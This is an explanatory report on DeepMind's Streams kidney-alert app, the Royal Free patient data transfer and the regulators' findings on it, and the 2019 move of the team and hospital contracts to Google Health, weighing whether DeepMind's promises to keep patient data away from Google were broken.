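# DeepMind Health's move into Google Health and its promises about patient data

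## Streams, the Royal Free and the first dispute over patient records

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company in the same corporate group as Google, launched its health unit, DeepMind Health, in February 2016. The unit's best-known product was Streams, a phone app that showed hospital clinicians test results and alerted them to patients with failing kidneys. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust was the first hospital group to use it. An NHS trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals in England's National Health Service and signs its own contracts. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. According to the Royal Free's website, the trust replaced its agreements with DeepMind with new ones with Google Health UK in September 2019. Critics called the move a breach of trust because DeepMind and its partner hospitals had said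 for more than two years that patient data would never be linked to Google. DeepMind and the hospitals replied that the hospitals controlled the data exactly as before.

This was the second dispute over Streams. The first began in 2016 and concerned how the Royal Free had originally handed over its patient records.

### What Streams did

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects up to 15% of adults admitted to UK hospitals, according to *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019). Clinicians usually detect it when a blood test shows a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. NHS England had already told hospitals to put a standard algorithm into their laboratory systems to catch such rises. The algorithm uses a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no steps, to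 compare a patient's new result with earlier ones and grade any injury from stage 1 to stage 3.

The weak point was getting results to doctors. At the Royal Free, doctors tended to read results in batches on desktop computers at the end of the working day, and laboratory staff telephoned the ward about worrying ones. Streams ran the NHS decision tree on each result as it came in and sent alerts to a handful of dedicated iPhones carried by kidney specialists and specialist nurses. The app also showed them the patient's creatinine trend and medical history, which staff had previously pieced together from several hospital systems. In *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*, a High Court ruling on a later lawsuit over the records, the judge Heather Williams (2023) drew on evidence from Cían Hughes, a doctor who played a central role in building the app. Hughes confirmed that the decision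 tree uses no artificial intelligence and put the number of kidney alerts from Streams at about 52,000.

In October 2015 Google and DeepMind asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a study that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury. The committee approved it in November, but the companies told the court that they never pursued the project.

Connell and Montgomery's team, drawn from University College London, the Royal Free and DeepMind, studied whether patients who arrived at the emergency department with a kidney injury did better with Streams. The Royal Free Hospital had introduced Streams together with a specialist response team and a care protocol. The comparison hospital, Barnet General, was in the same trust but had introduced none of these. The researchers compared results from May to September 2017, after the launch, with those from May 2016 to January 2017.

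The researchers' main measure was the share of patients whose creatinine had returned to within 120% of its usual level by the time they left hospital. That share did not jump when Streams was introduced; the odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no change. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.56 to 1.87, was wide enough to include a sizeable benefit or harm. There was also no clear jump in 30-day survival, dialysis, or admission to intensive care or a kidney unit. The weekly trend in recovery improved slightly at the Royal Free Hospital, but the difference from Barnet's trend was not statistically significant, and the improvement was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

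The quality of care is where the gains showed up:

| Measure at the Royal Free Hospital | Before Streams | After Streams | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injuries that staff did not recognise | 33 of 266 (12.4%) | 8 of 242 (3.3%) | Yes |
| Median time to stop or adjust kidney-damaging drugs | 207.5 minutes | 145 minutes | Yes, narrowly |
| Median time to treat sepsis, infection or fluid loss | 114 minutes | 100 minutes | No |
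| Median time to kidney recovery | 2 days | 3 days | No |

A specialist typically reviewed an alert 11.5 minutes after Streams generated it. Digital Health's *DeepMind's Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds* (2019) also reported that the average cost of an admission fell by 17%, or £2,123 per patient.

Staff missed fewer cases, though the team had no Barnet figures for missed cases to compare this with. A benefit to patients' health remained unproven. Connell and colleagues offered several possible reasons: the damage may often have set in before patients reached hospital, Barnet was running its own improvement projects, and the study may have been too small to detect a subtle effect. They also could not separate the app's effect from the specialist team's.

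### Who owned DeepMind, and who controlled the data

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. After Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, DeepMind was formally a separate Alphabet company alongside Google. The legal scholar Julia Powles and the journalist Hal Hodson gave this distinction little weight. In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), the most detailed early critique of the Royal Free deal, they called the whole group Google and pointed out that Google handled DeepMind's press relations until at least October 2016.

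Both disputes also depended on the distinction in data protection law between data controllers and data processors. A controller decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles the data for the controller, only on the controller's instructions, and cannot lawfully use them for its own projects. With Streams, the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind the processor. The trust wanted its patients' blood results checked for kidney injury, and DeepMind stored the results, ran the app and fixed its faults. When the trust decided in 2016–17 that it no longer wanted Streams to hold data from before about November 2014, it told DeepMind to delete them.

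The controller carries most of the legal responsibility, and Powles and Hodson doubted that DeepMind was only a processor. They argued that a company's legal role depends on what it does, not on what an agreement calls it. They compared DeepMind to a tracking firm that helps a car rental company recover its cars. The rental company sets the overall purpose, but the tracking firm uses its own expertise to decide what data to collect and how to analyse them, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not regard such a firm as a mere processor. DeepMind was structuring and formatting an entire trust's records by methods that the trust had never shown it understood, and Powles and Hodson thought this arguably made DeepMind a joint controller.

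The University of Cambridge reported that the Royal Free and DeepMind rejected the paper in a joint response, saying that it contained errors and misrepresented how the NHS uses technology. Powles and Hodson called those accusations unsubstantiated. In its eventual finding, the regulator still treated DeepMind as a data processor.

### The 2015 agreement

The Royal Free and University College London approached DeepMind in 2015, after an earlier university project on detecting kidney injury had ended. The trust then signed an information sharing agreement with Google UK Limited, on 29 September 2015 according to Powles and Hodson, or 30 September according to the trust's own list of documents. DeepMind appears in the agreement as "a group within Google UK Ltd".

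The agreement's purposes, all under the name Patient Rescue, included kidney alerts as well as diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It was to run until 29 September 2017. Google and DeepMind later maintained that they built only the kidney app and used the data for nothing else. The patients' lawyers could not contradict this, Williams noted, but they complained that nobody had explained when or why the wider project was dropped.

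In October 2015 the trust had its existing secure data feed to University College London switched to DeepMind. It also sent up to four years of past records. These covered admissions, discharges, transfers, test orders and results, and coded diagnoses, many of them with names, addresses and dates of birth. The ICO later put the number of patients at about 1.6 million. DeepMind kept the data on its own servers in a rented, locked section of a British data centre, apart from the group's other data, and few of its staff had access. Nobody told the patients, asked their permission or gave them a chance to opt out.

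In January 2016 DeepMind and the Royal Free also signed a memorandum of understanding about a much wider partnership. DeepMind announced its work with the trust the following month without mentioning how many patient records it held. Hodson revealed the number in *New Scientist* on 29 April 2016. The records included information about HIV, drug overdoses and abortions. Google replied that the app was only for kidney disease, which was a fair description of the app but did not explain why the contract allowed so much more.

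On 10 November 2016 the Royal Free ended the agreement early with a termination letter to Google UK Limited and signed a services agreement and an information processing agreement with DeepMind, as the enclosures to the Royal Free's *Request for Information* (2016) show. The new partnership was to last five years, and DeepMind published the contracts with minor redactions. The trust's contract had therefore been with a Google company for the first thirteen months of the project, which fits poorly with the later assurances about keeping patient data away from Google.

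### The regulators' findings

Replacing the contract did not settle whether the original transfer had been lawful. Hospital staff routinely share records with one another without asking the patient. They rely on implied consent, the assumption that people who come for treatment agree to let those treating them see their notes. Implied consent covers only direct care, meaning work that contributes to that particular patient's care. The Royal Free relied on implied consent for the transfer to DeepMind.

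Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidential patient information, did not accept this. In *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind*, a letter of 16 December 2016 to the trust's medical director, Stephen Powis, she wrote that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. She also did not think patients would have expected their information to be shared in this way.

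Powis (2016) replied within a week that the trust had used identifiable data only to test Streams before its launch, never to develop it. That is hard to reconcile with the trust's July letter to Caldicott, which described three short rounds of testing "with a focus on refining the design and functionality of the application" (Royal Free, 2016). Caldicott was not persuaded. In February 2017 she wrote again, in a letter later leaked to Sky News, that the transfer was for testing and that an app still under test could play only a limited part in anyone's care. The trust replied publicly, in its *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement*, that no responsible hospital would switch on a system without checking it against real data. Caldicott agreed that testing mattered but objected to the legal basis for it and to the use of 1.6 million people's records.

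On 3 July 2017, the ICO ruled that the Royal Free, as data controller, had breached four of the eight principles of the Data Protection Act 1998. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO found that patients could not object to the processing because they did not know about it. Someone who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected an outside company to receive their records for testing an app. The ICO also found that the trust had not shown that it needed to use 1.6 million records, and that its agreement with Google did too little to limit the data or their use. The ICO imposed no fine and let Streams continue, but the trust had to sign an undertaking to correct the failings, which included commissioning an independent audit.

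The ICO made no finding against DeepMind, but Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, and his colleague Dominic King accepted some of the blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had underestimated the rules around patient data, had been wrong not to publicise the work in 2015, and should have signed a more detailed agreement. They also stressed that the ICO had recognised that the trust had controlled the data throughout.

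Andrew Prismall, a patient, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone in the transfer. The companies argued that the ICO had misunderstood the tests. They said the system held data on all 1.6 million patients, but clinicians opened the records of only 200 to 300. Williams did not resolve that disagreement. The lawsuit failed in 2023, and a London court refused to revive it in December 2024, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The companies had mainly argued that the patients' circumstances varied too much for a single claim, so the lawsuit's failure does little to vindicate the transfer.

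The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit, which the Royal Free published in June 2018. In *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018), Linklaters concluded that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful, with room for improvement. The auditors found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams, and under the trust's direction. King (2018) reported in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* that they asked for fairly modest changes on DeepMind's side. These included adding a clause obliging DeepMind to warn the trust if an instruction seemed to break data protection law, and ending the 2016 memorandum.

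But Linklaters also concluded that the earlier testing had not breached patients' confidentiality. The auditors reasoned that a disclosure is acceptable if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Caldicott objected strongly in a letter to the ICO (National Data Guardian, 2018). She argued that the test should be what patients reasonably expect, and that the auditors had relied on a case about anonymised data decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. She conceded that only a court could rule on the point, and none has done so over Streams.

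The ICO closed its case in July 2019, with "no further outstanding concerns" about how Streams was then handling data. A month later, Caldicott repeated that implied consent had been the wrong basis for the original transfer. The Royal Free signed with Google again within weeks.

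## How the team and the hospital contracts moved to Google, 2018 to 2021

The Royal Free's September 2019 agreement completed a reorganisation that had begun ten months earlier, when Google appointed David Feinberg, the chief executive of Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system with its own hospitals and insurance plan. Google's health projects overlapped and were spread across many business groups, and the company wanted one person to organise them, according to CNBC's reporting in KFF Health News' *CEO Of Geisinger Is Moving To Google To Head Health Care Venture* (2018). Geisinger announced in a press release on 8 November 2018, printed in Press Enterprise's *Feinberg leaving Geisinger to head Google health initiatives* (2018), that he would leave on 3 January 2019.

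Jeff Dean, Google's head of artificial intelligence, confirmed Feinberg's hiring the next day. Mukherjee (2018) reported in *Brainstorm Health* that the job would also involve working with other Alphabet companies, including the life sciences firm Verily. Feinberg's new division was called Google Health. On 13 November, four days after Dean's message, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google.

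*Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018), co-written by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, argued that Google could take the Streams app to far more hospitals. It said that Google's experience of building products for billions of users was one reason DeepMind had joined the company in 2014. It also set out the aim of making Streams "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere". That would have been a very different product from the existing app, which used no AI. *Google to reabsorb AI enterprise, DeepMind* (Fischer, 2018) quoted a spokesperson who said DeepMind needed more resources and expertise to expand.

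According to Bloomberg's *Google Merges DeepMind Health App With Other AI Efforts*, the Streams team and the people working on clinical evaluations of algorithms would move to Google, while health staff doing more fundamental research would stay at DeepMind. The DeepMind Health name would disappear. Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon who had been the unit's clinical director, would lead the transferred team from London.

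### Why the contracts did not move with the team

DeepMind could reassign its own employees, but it needed the hospital trusts' agreement to transfer their contracts to another company. Each contract was between a trust and DeepMind Technologies, the company's legal entity. Replacing DeepMind with Google required a novation, which substitutes a new party for an existing one and needs every party's consent. As data controllers, the trusts also had to authorise Google before it could handle any patient records.

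King relied on this when critics accused DeepMind of breaking its word about Google. In tweets quoted in Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’*, he wrote that "at this stage" no contract had moved and that DeepMind still stored the data in the same place. He said that nothing would change, and no contracts or data would move, until the partner hospitals had agreed and had undertaken "any necessary engagement, including with patients". His "at this stage" was accurate, but it also implied that this could change. DeepMind told Fischer that it was already talking to all its NHS partners about the transition.

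The Royal Free also promised, in Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018), that "nothing will change without our consent". It added that all Streams data was held in a British data centre that had passed NHS audits. The government left the matter to the hospitals and the law. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* quoted a Department of Health and Social Care spokesperson who supported technology that helped patients but said that such projects must safeguard patient data.

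Each trust could therefore refuse, but one that wanted to keep Streams had, in practice, no other supplier. DeepMind was giving up the business of supplying software to hospitals, and the people who ran the app were leaving for Google. Accepting was also cheap, because DeepMind was providing Streams essentially free for the first five years, according to TechCrunch.

The trusts took most of a year to decide, and Silicon UK's *Google Completes Integration of DeepMind Health* attributed the delay in moving DeepMind's staff to this. Meanwhile, DeepMind's hospital work continued. Health Business reported that Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London, a partner since December 2016, began rolling out Streams in January 2019. DeepMind had announced two months earlier that Google would take over the team. In an interview Google (2019) published in June 2019, Feinberg still spoke of "Google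 and DeepMind Health" as two sources of research and apps.

### The research projects move too

In November 2018 DeepMind had presented the move as mainly about Streams. TechCrunch and Digital Health's *DeepMind’s Streams technology team to join Google* (2018) both quoted the announcement as saying that DeepMind would continue "fundamental health research with partners in academia, the NHS and beyond". It would work with the teams at Google when it had results worth bringing into hospitals. Fischer listed three projects that DeepMind would keep: algorithms for detecting eye disease, planning radiotherapy and predicting when patients would deteriorate. DeepMind has since reworded the announcement on its website, which now mentions research with "academic partners" but not with the NHS.

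All three projects went to Google. On 18 September 2019, King announced in a post published by DeepMind (2019) that the health team had officially joined Google Health. He said its research partnerships with Moorfields Eye Hospital, University College London Hospitals and the US Department of Veterans Affairs would continue there.

King did not explain why the research had moved as well. The Moorfields project may no longer have counted as fundamental research. In August 2018, Moorfields and DeepMind had announced that their system recommended the correct referral 94% of the time for more than 50 eye diseases, matching leading specialists. The next steps were clinical trials and regulatory approval. Bloomberg reported that people who evaluated algorithms in clinics were always going to move to Google.

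That explanation fits the University College London Hospitals project less well, because the trust still described its work as research and said that largely the same experts would carry it out. Another possibility is that Google's plans for DeepMind had grown. Business Insider's *Google is finally absorbing a healthcare business* cited a source who said that Google intended to take more control of DeepMind's "applied" division, which turned research into products, and to leave DeepMind as "a private university for AI in Britain". Suleyman, who had led that division, was on leave by then. The September list of partners is consistent with this account, though it came from a single unnamed source.

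Moorfields had also agreed to put its research data on Google's computers well before its contract moved to Google. In a November 2018 notice, included in Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019), the hospital said that the data used to train the AI would move to Google's cloud because the research needed more processing power. Access would initially be in the UK and the US, and the arrangement "may one day include cloud facilities globally". The hospital said that the data were encrypted and stripped of anything that could identify a patient, and that only the researchers could see them. It did not mention in the notice that DeepMind's health team was leaving for Google.

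### What the six trusts decided

DeepMind had agreements with six NHS trusts, four for Streams and two for research. Two days after King's post, Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported that five of the trusts had transferred their agreements to Google.

| Trust | Project | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Streams, in use | Replaced its agreements with new ones with Google Health UK | The app could grow and support more doctors |
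| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams, in use | Transferred its agreement | Clinicians could see test results securely on mobile devices |
| Taunton and Somerset | Streams, no longer in use after a pilot in 2018 | Novated its agreements to Google Health UK | The contract had two years left to run |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | AI research on eye scans | Transferred its agreements | Google's resources and expertise would bring the benefits of AI to more patients |
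| University College London Hospitals | AI research on radiotherapy for head and neck cancer | Transferred its agreement | Google's scale could bring breakthroughs to patients faster |
| Yeovil District Hospital | Streams, under evaluation | Ended its contract | The hospital did not need the app |

Only two of the four Streams partners were using the app. Digital Health's *Google's DeepMind will deploy Streams at Taunton and Somerset* (2017) reported that the trust had signed up for five years, but it had dropped the app after the pilot. David Shannon, its director of strategic development, still said the trust would continue to work with Google Health. Keeping a nearly free contract may have been the easiest way to do so.

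Yeovil had also agreed to a five-year partnership. It would use Streams for tasks such as recording patients' heart rate and blood pressure, according to DeepMind's *Bringing Streams to Yeovil District Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2017). Less than two years later, the hospital concluded that the app was "not necessary for our organisation at the current time". It did not mention privacy, and it planned to remain an "anchor partner" of Google Health and take part in conversations about new technology. Yeovil's departure is therefore weak evidence that hospitals were uneasy about Google.

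The agreements also covered different kinds of data. The radiotherapy project was to use around 700 anonymised scans of former patients, according to Digital Health's *Google Deepmind trial to improve cancer treatment* (2016). Streams needed identifiable records, because a doctor who receives an alert has to know which patient it concerns. PYMNTS's *UK Hospitals Sign Patient Data Deals With Google* summarised a Financial Times report that the data shared under the new agreements included medical histories, diagnoses, treatment dates and ethnic origin.

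PYMNTS also reported that Google declined to publish the agreements. DeepMind had published its 2016 contracts with the Royal Free, so outsiders could read what it was allowed to do with patients' records. After the transfer, they had to rely much more on what Google and the trusts chose to tell them.

### What the trusts told patients

Royal Free London added a reassuring three-sentence update about Google Health UK to older Streams press releases on its website. The update said that the app and its team had moved so that Streams could support more doctors, and that the trust had replaced its agreements "after careful consideration". Below the update, one of those press releases, the trust's 2017 reply to Caldicott, still carried the old assurance that the trust's data had never been shared with any Google services, products or advertising.

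The Royal Free told Digital Health that it remained the data controller, kept control of all personal data "at all times" and decided how to use them. University College London Hospitals told the same outlet that it would keep control of its anonymised data. It said that only a limited number of researchers could see the data, for approved research, and that the system would log their access automatically. Moorfields Eye Hospital focused on the benefits, and its consultant Pearse Keane hoped that the technology could help save the sight of millions of people.

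The Royal Free and Moorfields notices each announced a decision the trust had already made. Neither described any consultation with patients beforehand, although King had said in 2018 that hospitals would first undertake any necessary engagement, leaving them to judge what was necessary. In the DeepMind post, he described the ten months as time for the partners to ask questions, understand the plans and decide whether to continue.

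The larger practical change for Royal Free patients was where the trust planned to keep their data. In November 2018 the trust had pointed to its British data centre as a safeguard. In September 2019 it told Digital Health that Streams would migrate to Google Cloud Platform, the computing service Google rents to other organisations. The trust said this would make the system more resilient and let it bring Streams to Barnet Hospital, the comparison site in Connell and colleagues' study. It promised that the migration would comply with data protection law and NHS rules.

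Barnet was due to start using Streams in January 2020, and up to 60 doctors and nurses would receive its alerts, according to Digital Health's *Google Health's Streams app to go live at Barnet Hospital* (2020). The Royal Free trust had linked the Barnet launch to the cloud move, so the migration had probably happened by then. The trust said that personal data could be used only to provide the app. It hoped to extend Streams to other life-threatening conditions, beginning with sepsis.

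### The end of Streams and of the Google Health division

Google gave up on the Streams app the following year, and by then it was also taking apart the division that ran it. Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that Google moved more than 130 health employees to its search division and to Fitbit, its maker of fitness trackers, in June 2021. On 20 August, Kahn (2021) reported in *Google Health chief leaves to become CEO of health tech company Cerner* that Feinberg was leaving to run Cerner, one of the world's largest suppliers of electronic health records. Kahn wrote that the division had more than 500 staff and judged that it had struggled to make much of a mark on the industry.

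A leaked memo soon showed that Google was breaking up the division altogether, according to ASCP's *Tech Giants Continue Efforts to Disrupt Healthcare Despite Google Health Shutdown* (2021). Its projects went to other parts of the company, and the health AI group would now report to the head of search and AI. Google stayed in healthcare and told Kahn that it had increased its health investments across the company. But it had given up on putting its health work under one leader, the arrangement DeepMind's team had joined less than two years before.

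News that Google would retire Streams came within days. Business Insider's *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021) attributed this to the break-up. Google told Olsen that it had made the decision before the reorganisation because it wanted to focus on a single clinical tool, Care Studio. Care Studio helps clinicians search medical records, and American hospitals were already piloting it.

Olsen wrote, citing TechCrunch, that nearly all NHS trusts had already stopped using Streams. The Royal Free was the only trust that Google confirmed was still using it. Only the Royal Free and Imperial had been using the app in September 2019, so Imperial had presumably dropped it too. Streams had not become the AI assistant that DeepMind had envisaged in 2018.

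Google said that the Royal Free would continue with Streams "for the near future". The trust's five-year partnership, dating from 2016, was about to end. Olsen did not report what would replace the app or what would happen to the patient data. Under UK data protection law, a processor must delete or return personal data when its service ends, and the controller chooses which, so the decision was up to the Royal Free.

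## What was promised about Google, and whether the move broke it

The hospital trusts consented to the move, but DeepMind had made its promises about Google to the public, and patients had no part in the novation. From 2016 onwards, DeepMind and the hospitals worded these promises in several ways, some of which were easier to reconcile with the move than others.

### The assurances

Suleyman gave the best-known version of the promise on 5 July 2016, in a Medium post titled *DeepMind Health: our commitment to the NHS*. He wrote that "at no stage" would patient data "ever be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". The sentence began "DeepMind operates autonomously from Google", as quoted in The Verge's *Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app* (2018). Suleyman said the company had been clear about this from the outset. Powles and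 Hodson also cite a *Guardian* article for the same assurance. It appeared on 24 February 2016, the day DeepMind announced its work with the Royal Free.

The frequently asked questions (FAQ) on DeepMind's website included the pledge that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", as quoted by ITPro. This version used a different verb and left out products. *Google 'betrays patient trust' with DeepMind Health move* (Hern, 2018) dated this pledge to the start of DeepMind's work with the NHS.

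Imperial went further when it signed up for Streams in December 2016. According to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *New technology partnership to help patient safety and care*, patients' data "can never be combined with any Google services or accounts". The only barriers the trust described were its own control of the data and its agreement with DeepMind, although "can never" suggests that combining the data was impossible. Patients who were not reassured had little choice. Under the question "Can I opt out?", the trust replied that it had put the necessary safeguards in place and that mobile apps would become an unavoidable part of care.

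In May 2017, after Caldicott's criticism of the original transfer leaked, a DeepMind spokesperson said that the data had never been "combined with Google products, services or ads - and never will be", according to The Verge's *Google deepmind nhs patient data deal ndg letter*. The Royal Free responded to the same leak by saying that the data had never been shared with Google's services, products or advertising, but its statement did not cover the future. After announcing the move in November 2018, DeepMind still promised to keep patient data "strictly separate" from Google projects and other products, Computer Weekly reported.

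Suleyman had described the relationship with Google very differently in May 2016, shortly after *New Scientist* revealed how many records DeepMind held. He told the *Guardian* that "as Googlers" his team had the best infrastructure for sensitive data, and could draw on it because "we're such a core part of Google", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind co-founder attempts to soothe privacy concerns amid NHS data-sharing controversy*. Two months later he was reassuring people that DeepMind was autonomous. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can use its parent's security expertise and still run its own affairs, but he was citing DeepMind's closeness to Google to reassure people about security and its independence to reassure them about privacy.

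The paperwork at the time was closer to the May version. On 1 July 2016, four days before Suleyman's post, the Royal Free told Caldicott that Google (UK) Limited held the agreement for the server space Streams used, "for group contractual reasons". The trust's own data agreement was also with Google UK Limited until November. DeepMind had appointed outside experts to an Independent Review Panel to scrutinise its health work. The panel's *DeepMind Health Independent Review Annual Report* (2018) still referred to a company "with such a close relationship to Google".

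### Which promises the move broke

Streams became a Google product in 2019, and Google replaced DeepMind as the data processor. The Royal Free also planned to move Streams to Google's cloud, and had probably done so by early 2020. The table lists the assurances about the future and shows whether each of these changes broke them, on an ordinary reading of the words.

| Assurance | Streams becomes a Google product | Google becomes the data processor | Google's cloud stores the records |
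|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, July 2016: never "linked or associated with" Google accounts, products or services | Broken | Not by itself | Broken |
| DeepMind's FAQ: never "connected to" Google accounts or services | Probably broken | Not by itself | Broken |
| Imperial, December 2016: never "combined with" Google services or accounts | Not broken | Not broken | Doubtful |
| DeepMind, May 2017: never "combined with" Google products, services or ads | Not broken | Not broken | Doubtful |
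| DeepMind, November 2018: "strictly separate" from Google projects and other products | Not broken | Not broken | Doubtful |

Suleyman's wording is the hardest to reconcile with the move. "Associated with" is a loose phrase, and it is hard to see how records inside an app that Google owns and runs are not associated with a Google product. The FAQ did not mention products, so whether the move broke its promise depends on whether Streams counts as a Google service. Google ran Streams for hospitals under contract, which is a service in the everyday sense. DeepMind could reply that it meant the services people use with a Google account, such as Gmail.

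DeepMind has a stronger case on the change of processor. The assurances named accounts, products, services and ads, but none said that no Google company would ever handle the data. If Suleyman had meant that Google would have no legal role, his promise would have been false when he made it, because Google UK Limited already held the contracts. This helps DeepMind on the literal wording, but much less on the charge that it misled people, because someone who read that DeepMind operated autonomously would not have guessed that Google was the contracting party.

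Storage on Google Cloud Platform is the clearest breach of the two earliest wordings, because the platform is a product that Google sells as a service. DeepMind's best defence would be that a company renting out storage has no right to use what its customers keep there, and that the pledge was always about mixing medical records with Google's data about its users. The word "combined" expresses that idea fairly well, but DeepMind's own phrase "linked or associated" covers a good deal more.

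Joining patients' records to their Google accounts would have broken every version of the promise, but there is no public evidence that Google did this. In November 2018, Business Standard's *Data protection advocates cry foul as Google takes over health records* reported that critics feared the records might later be paired with Google's search engine and Gmail. Google said it would continue to ring-fence the data.

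The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring because outsiders could check so little. The Linklaters audit and the ICO's review both predate the new agreements, which Google declined to publish. Powles and Hodson (2018) had already complained that DeepMind advertised audits as a way to verify who had accessed the data, but that both DeepMind and the Royal Free had rebuffed their "numerous attempts" to get one done and see the results.

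The plan to add AI to Streams raised a similar problem. Imperial had told patients that its agreement with DeepMind did not allow the use of AI, so Imperial would have had to agree to new terms first. DeepMind had also repeatedly stressed that Streams used no AI, and Hern found the 2018 vision of an AI-powered assistant hard to reconcile with DeepMind's earlier statements about the app. Streams never became that assistant, so the hospitals never had to explain the change.

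### The critics and the replies

Powles rejected this reasoning, telling The Verge that "making this about semantics is a sleight of hand". She called it "an atrocious breach of trust" that Streams now belonged to Google after DeepMind had said it would never connect the two.

She called it "trust demolition" on Twitter, in a post that Slashdot's *Google Accused of 'Trust Demolition' Over Health App* (2018) reproduces from the BBC. The post put in quotation marks a promise to "never connect people's intimate, identifiable health data to Google". That is broader than the wording in Suleyman's post, the FAQ or the hospital's notice, which all specified accounts, products or services. Her reading was still a natural one, because Suleyman had put his promise directly after the claim that DeepMind was autonomous, and most readers would have taken the two together to mean that Google would not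 be involved.

Sam Smith of medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, thought the gap in the promise was elsewhere. He told The Verge that Suleyman and DeepMind had been "adamant they wouldn't give data to Google", but that this did not cover Alphabet giving the whole of DeepMind Health to Google. Suleyman could promise how DeepMind would behave, but not what its owner would do with it. This explains well how the assurance could have been sincere and still worth little, but it does not fully excuse Suleyman, since he co-wrote the announcement welcoming the move. On its website, medConfidential recorded that Streams had moved into Google, "breaking previous promises".

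Smith also noted that the hospitals could use break clauses to leave their contracts. He thought leaving would embarrass both the NHS and DeepMind.

In reply, a DeepMind spokesperson told both The Verge and Hern that patient data remained "under our partners' strict control", that the partners made all decisions about its use, and that the contracts, audits and data protection law applied as before. King accepted that the public was "rightly concerned" about patient data. "This data is not DeepMind's or Google's – it belongs to our partners", he told Digital Health, adding that the company processed it on their instructions and did "nothing more". The Royal Free said it had always controlled the data it shared and always would.

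Julian Huppert, the review panel's former chair, took the same view in a *Financial Times* article that the trade association BIIA reposted. "People's data remains under the strict control of the NHS hospitals", he said. He added that this would not change and that he was confident Google would handle the data judiciously. His support counts for more than DeepMind's own statements because he had spent two years scrutinising the company and his panel had criticised it in public, though DeepMind had set up and paid for the panel.

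These replies described the legal position correctly, since Google was bound by the same limits on a data processor as DeepMind had been. But a hospital can control its records completely and still hand them to Google to look after, so the replies about hospitals did not address what Suleyman had promised about Google.

DeepMind's own language had moved in the same direction. The November 2018 announcement by Hassabis and colleagues, as it now stands on DeepMind's website, says that data will remain under the partners' strict control and does not repeat the pledge about Google products. By September 2019, DeepMind was promising that the team would use patient data only to help improve care, under the partners' "oversight and instructions". Google could keep that promise, but it differed from the one made in 2016.

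### What anyone could enforce

Powles told the *Financial Times* that a promise to keep health data away from Google was "meaningless without a contractual back-up", and that the move proved it. She and Hodson had argued this since 2017. The original 2015 agreement did not say how the hospital's data would be kept apart from the other personal data held by Google, which makes its money from such data. Powles and Hodson concluded that the public assurances had "little to no legal foundation" in that agreement, though they saw no reason to doubt that DeepMind meant them.

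According to *Deepmind google uk nhs health data analysis*, a March 2017 article in The Verge, DeepMind answered that it had given its assurances in public and that the Data Protection Act already covered any attempt to combine the data with Google's, so the agreement did not need to mention it. DeepMind was partly right, but the Act also required a written contract binding the processor to the controller's instructions, and Powles and Hodson doubted that the 2015 agreement met that standard.

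The replacement contracts of 2016 strengthened the arrangement. Suleyman and King described the Royal Free's contract as "far more comprehensive" and said that DeepMind had signed similarly strong agreements with other trusts. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust told patients that DeepMind could process their data only for direct care and only as the trust directed. If Google had later matched a patient's blood results to their Gmail account without the trust's permission, the trust could have pursued it for breach of contract and the ICO could have investigated.

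DeepMind's promise to stay separate from Google had no comparable protection. Data protection law lets a hospital appoint any processor, including a Google company, that offers sufficient guarantees of security and compliance. The law therefore backed roughly the narrowest version of the promise, that nobody would combine patient records with Google's own data. The rest depended on DeepMind keeping its word. Powles was right about the part of the promise that the move broke, but "meaningless" is too strong for the part about combining data, which had legal force whether or not DeepMind repeated it in a blog post.

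It is also unclear how much a contractual ban on moving to Google would have achieved. The parties to a contract can change it whenever they all agree, and the five of six trusts that agreed to the move could have waived a ban in the same document. A ban might still have been useful, because each trust would have had to admit openly that it was giving up a protection it had advertised to patients. But patients were not parties to the agreements, and they would have needed rights of their own to stop the move against the hospitals' wishes.

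Patients did try to go to court over the earlier transfer of records. Prismall's lawsuit, which Claims Journal dates to 2022, was for misuse of private information. Hausfeld's *Prismall v Google* gives the claim period as October 2015 to 29 September 2017. DeepMind announced the move to Google more than a year later, so the lawsuit did not test whether the move was lawful or whether DeepMind had kept its word.

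Prismall used a representative action, in which one person can sue for a whole group without each member signing up. Everyone in the group must have the "same interest" in the claim. Because patients' circumstances differed, Prismall's lawyers tried to meet this requirement by relying only on what all the patients had in common and seeking damages for loss of control over their information. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) explains that a claim reduced to its "lowest common denominator" may be too thin to succeed.

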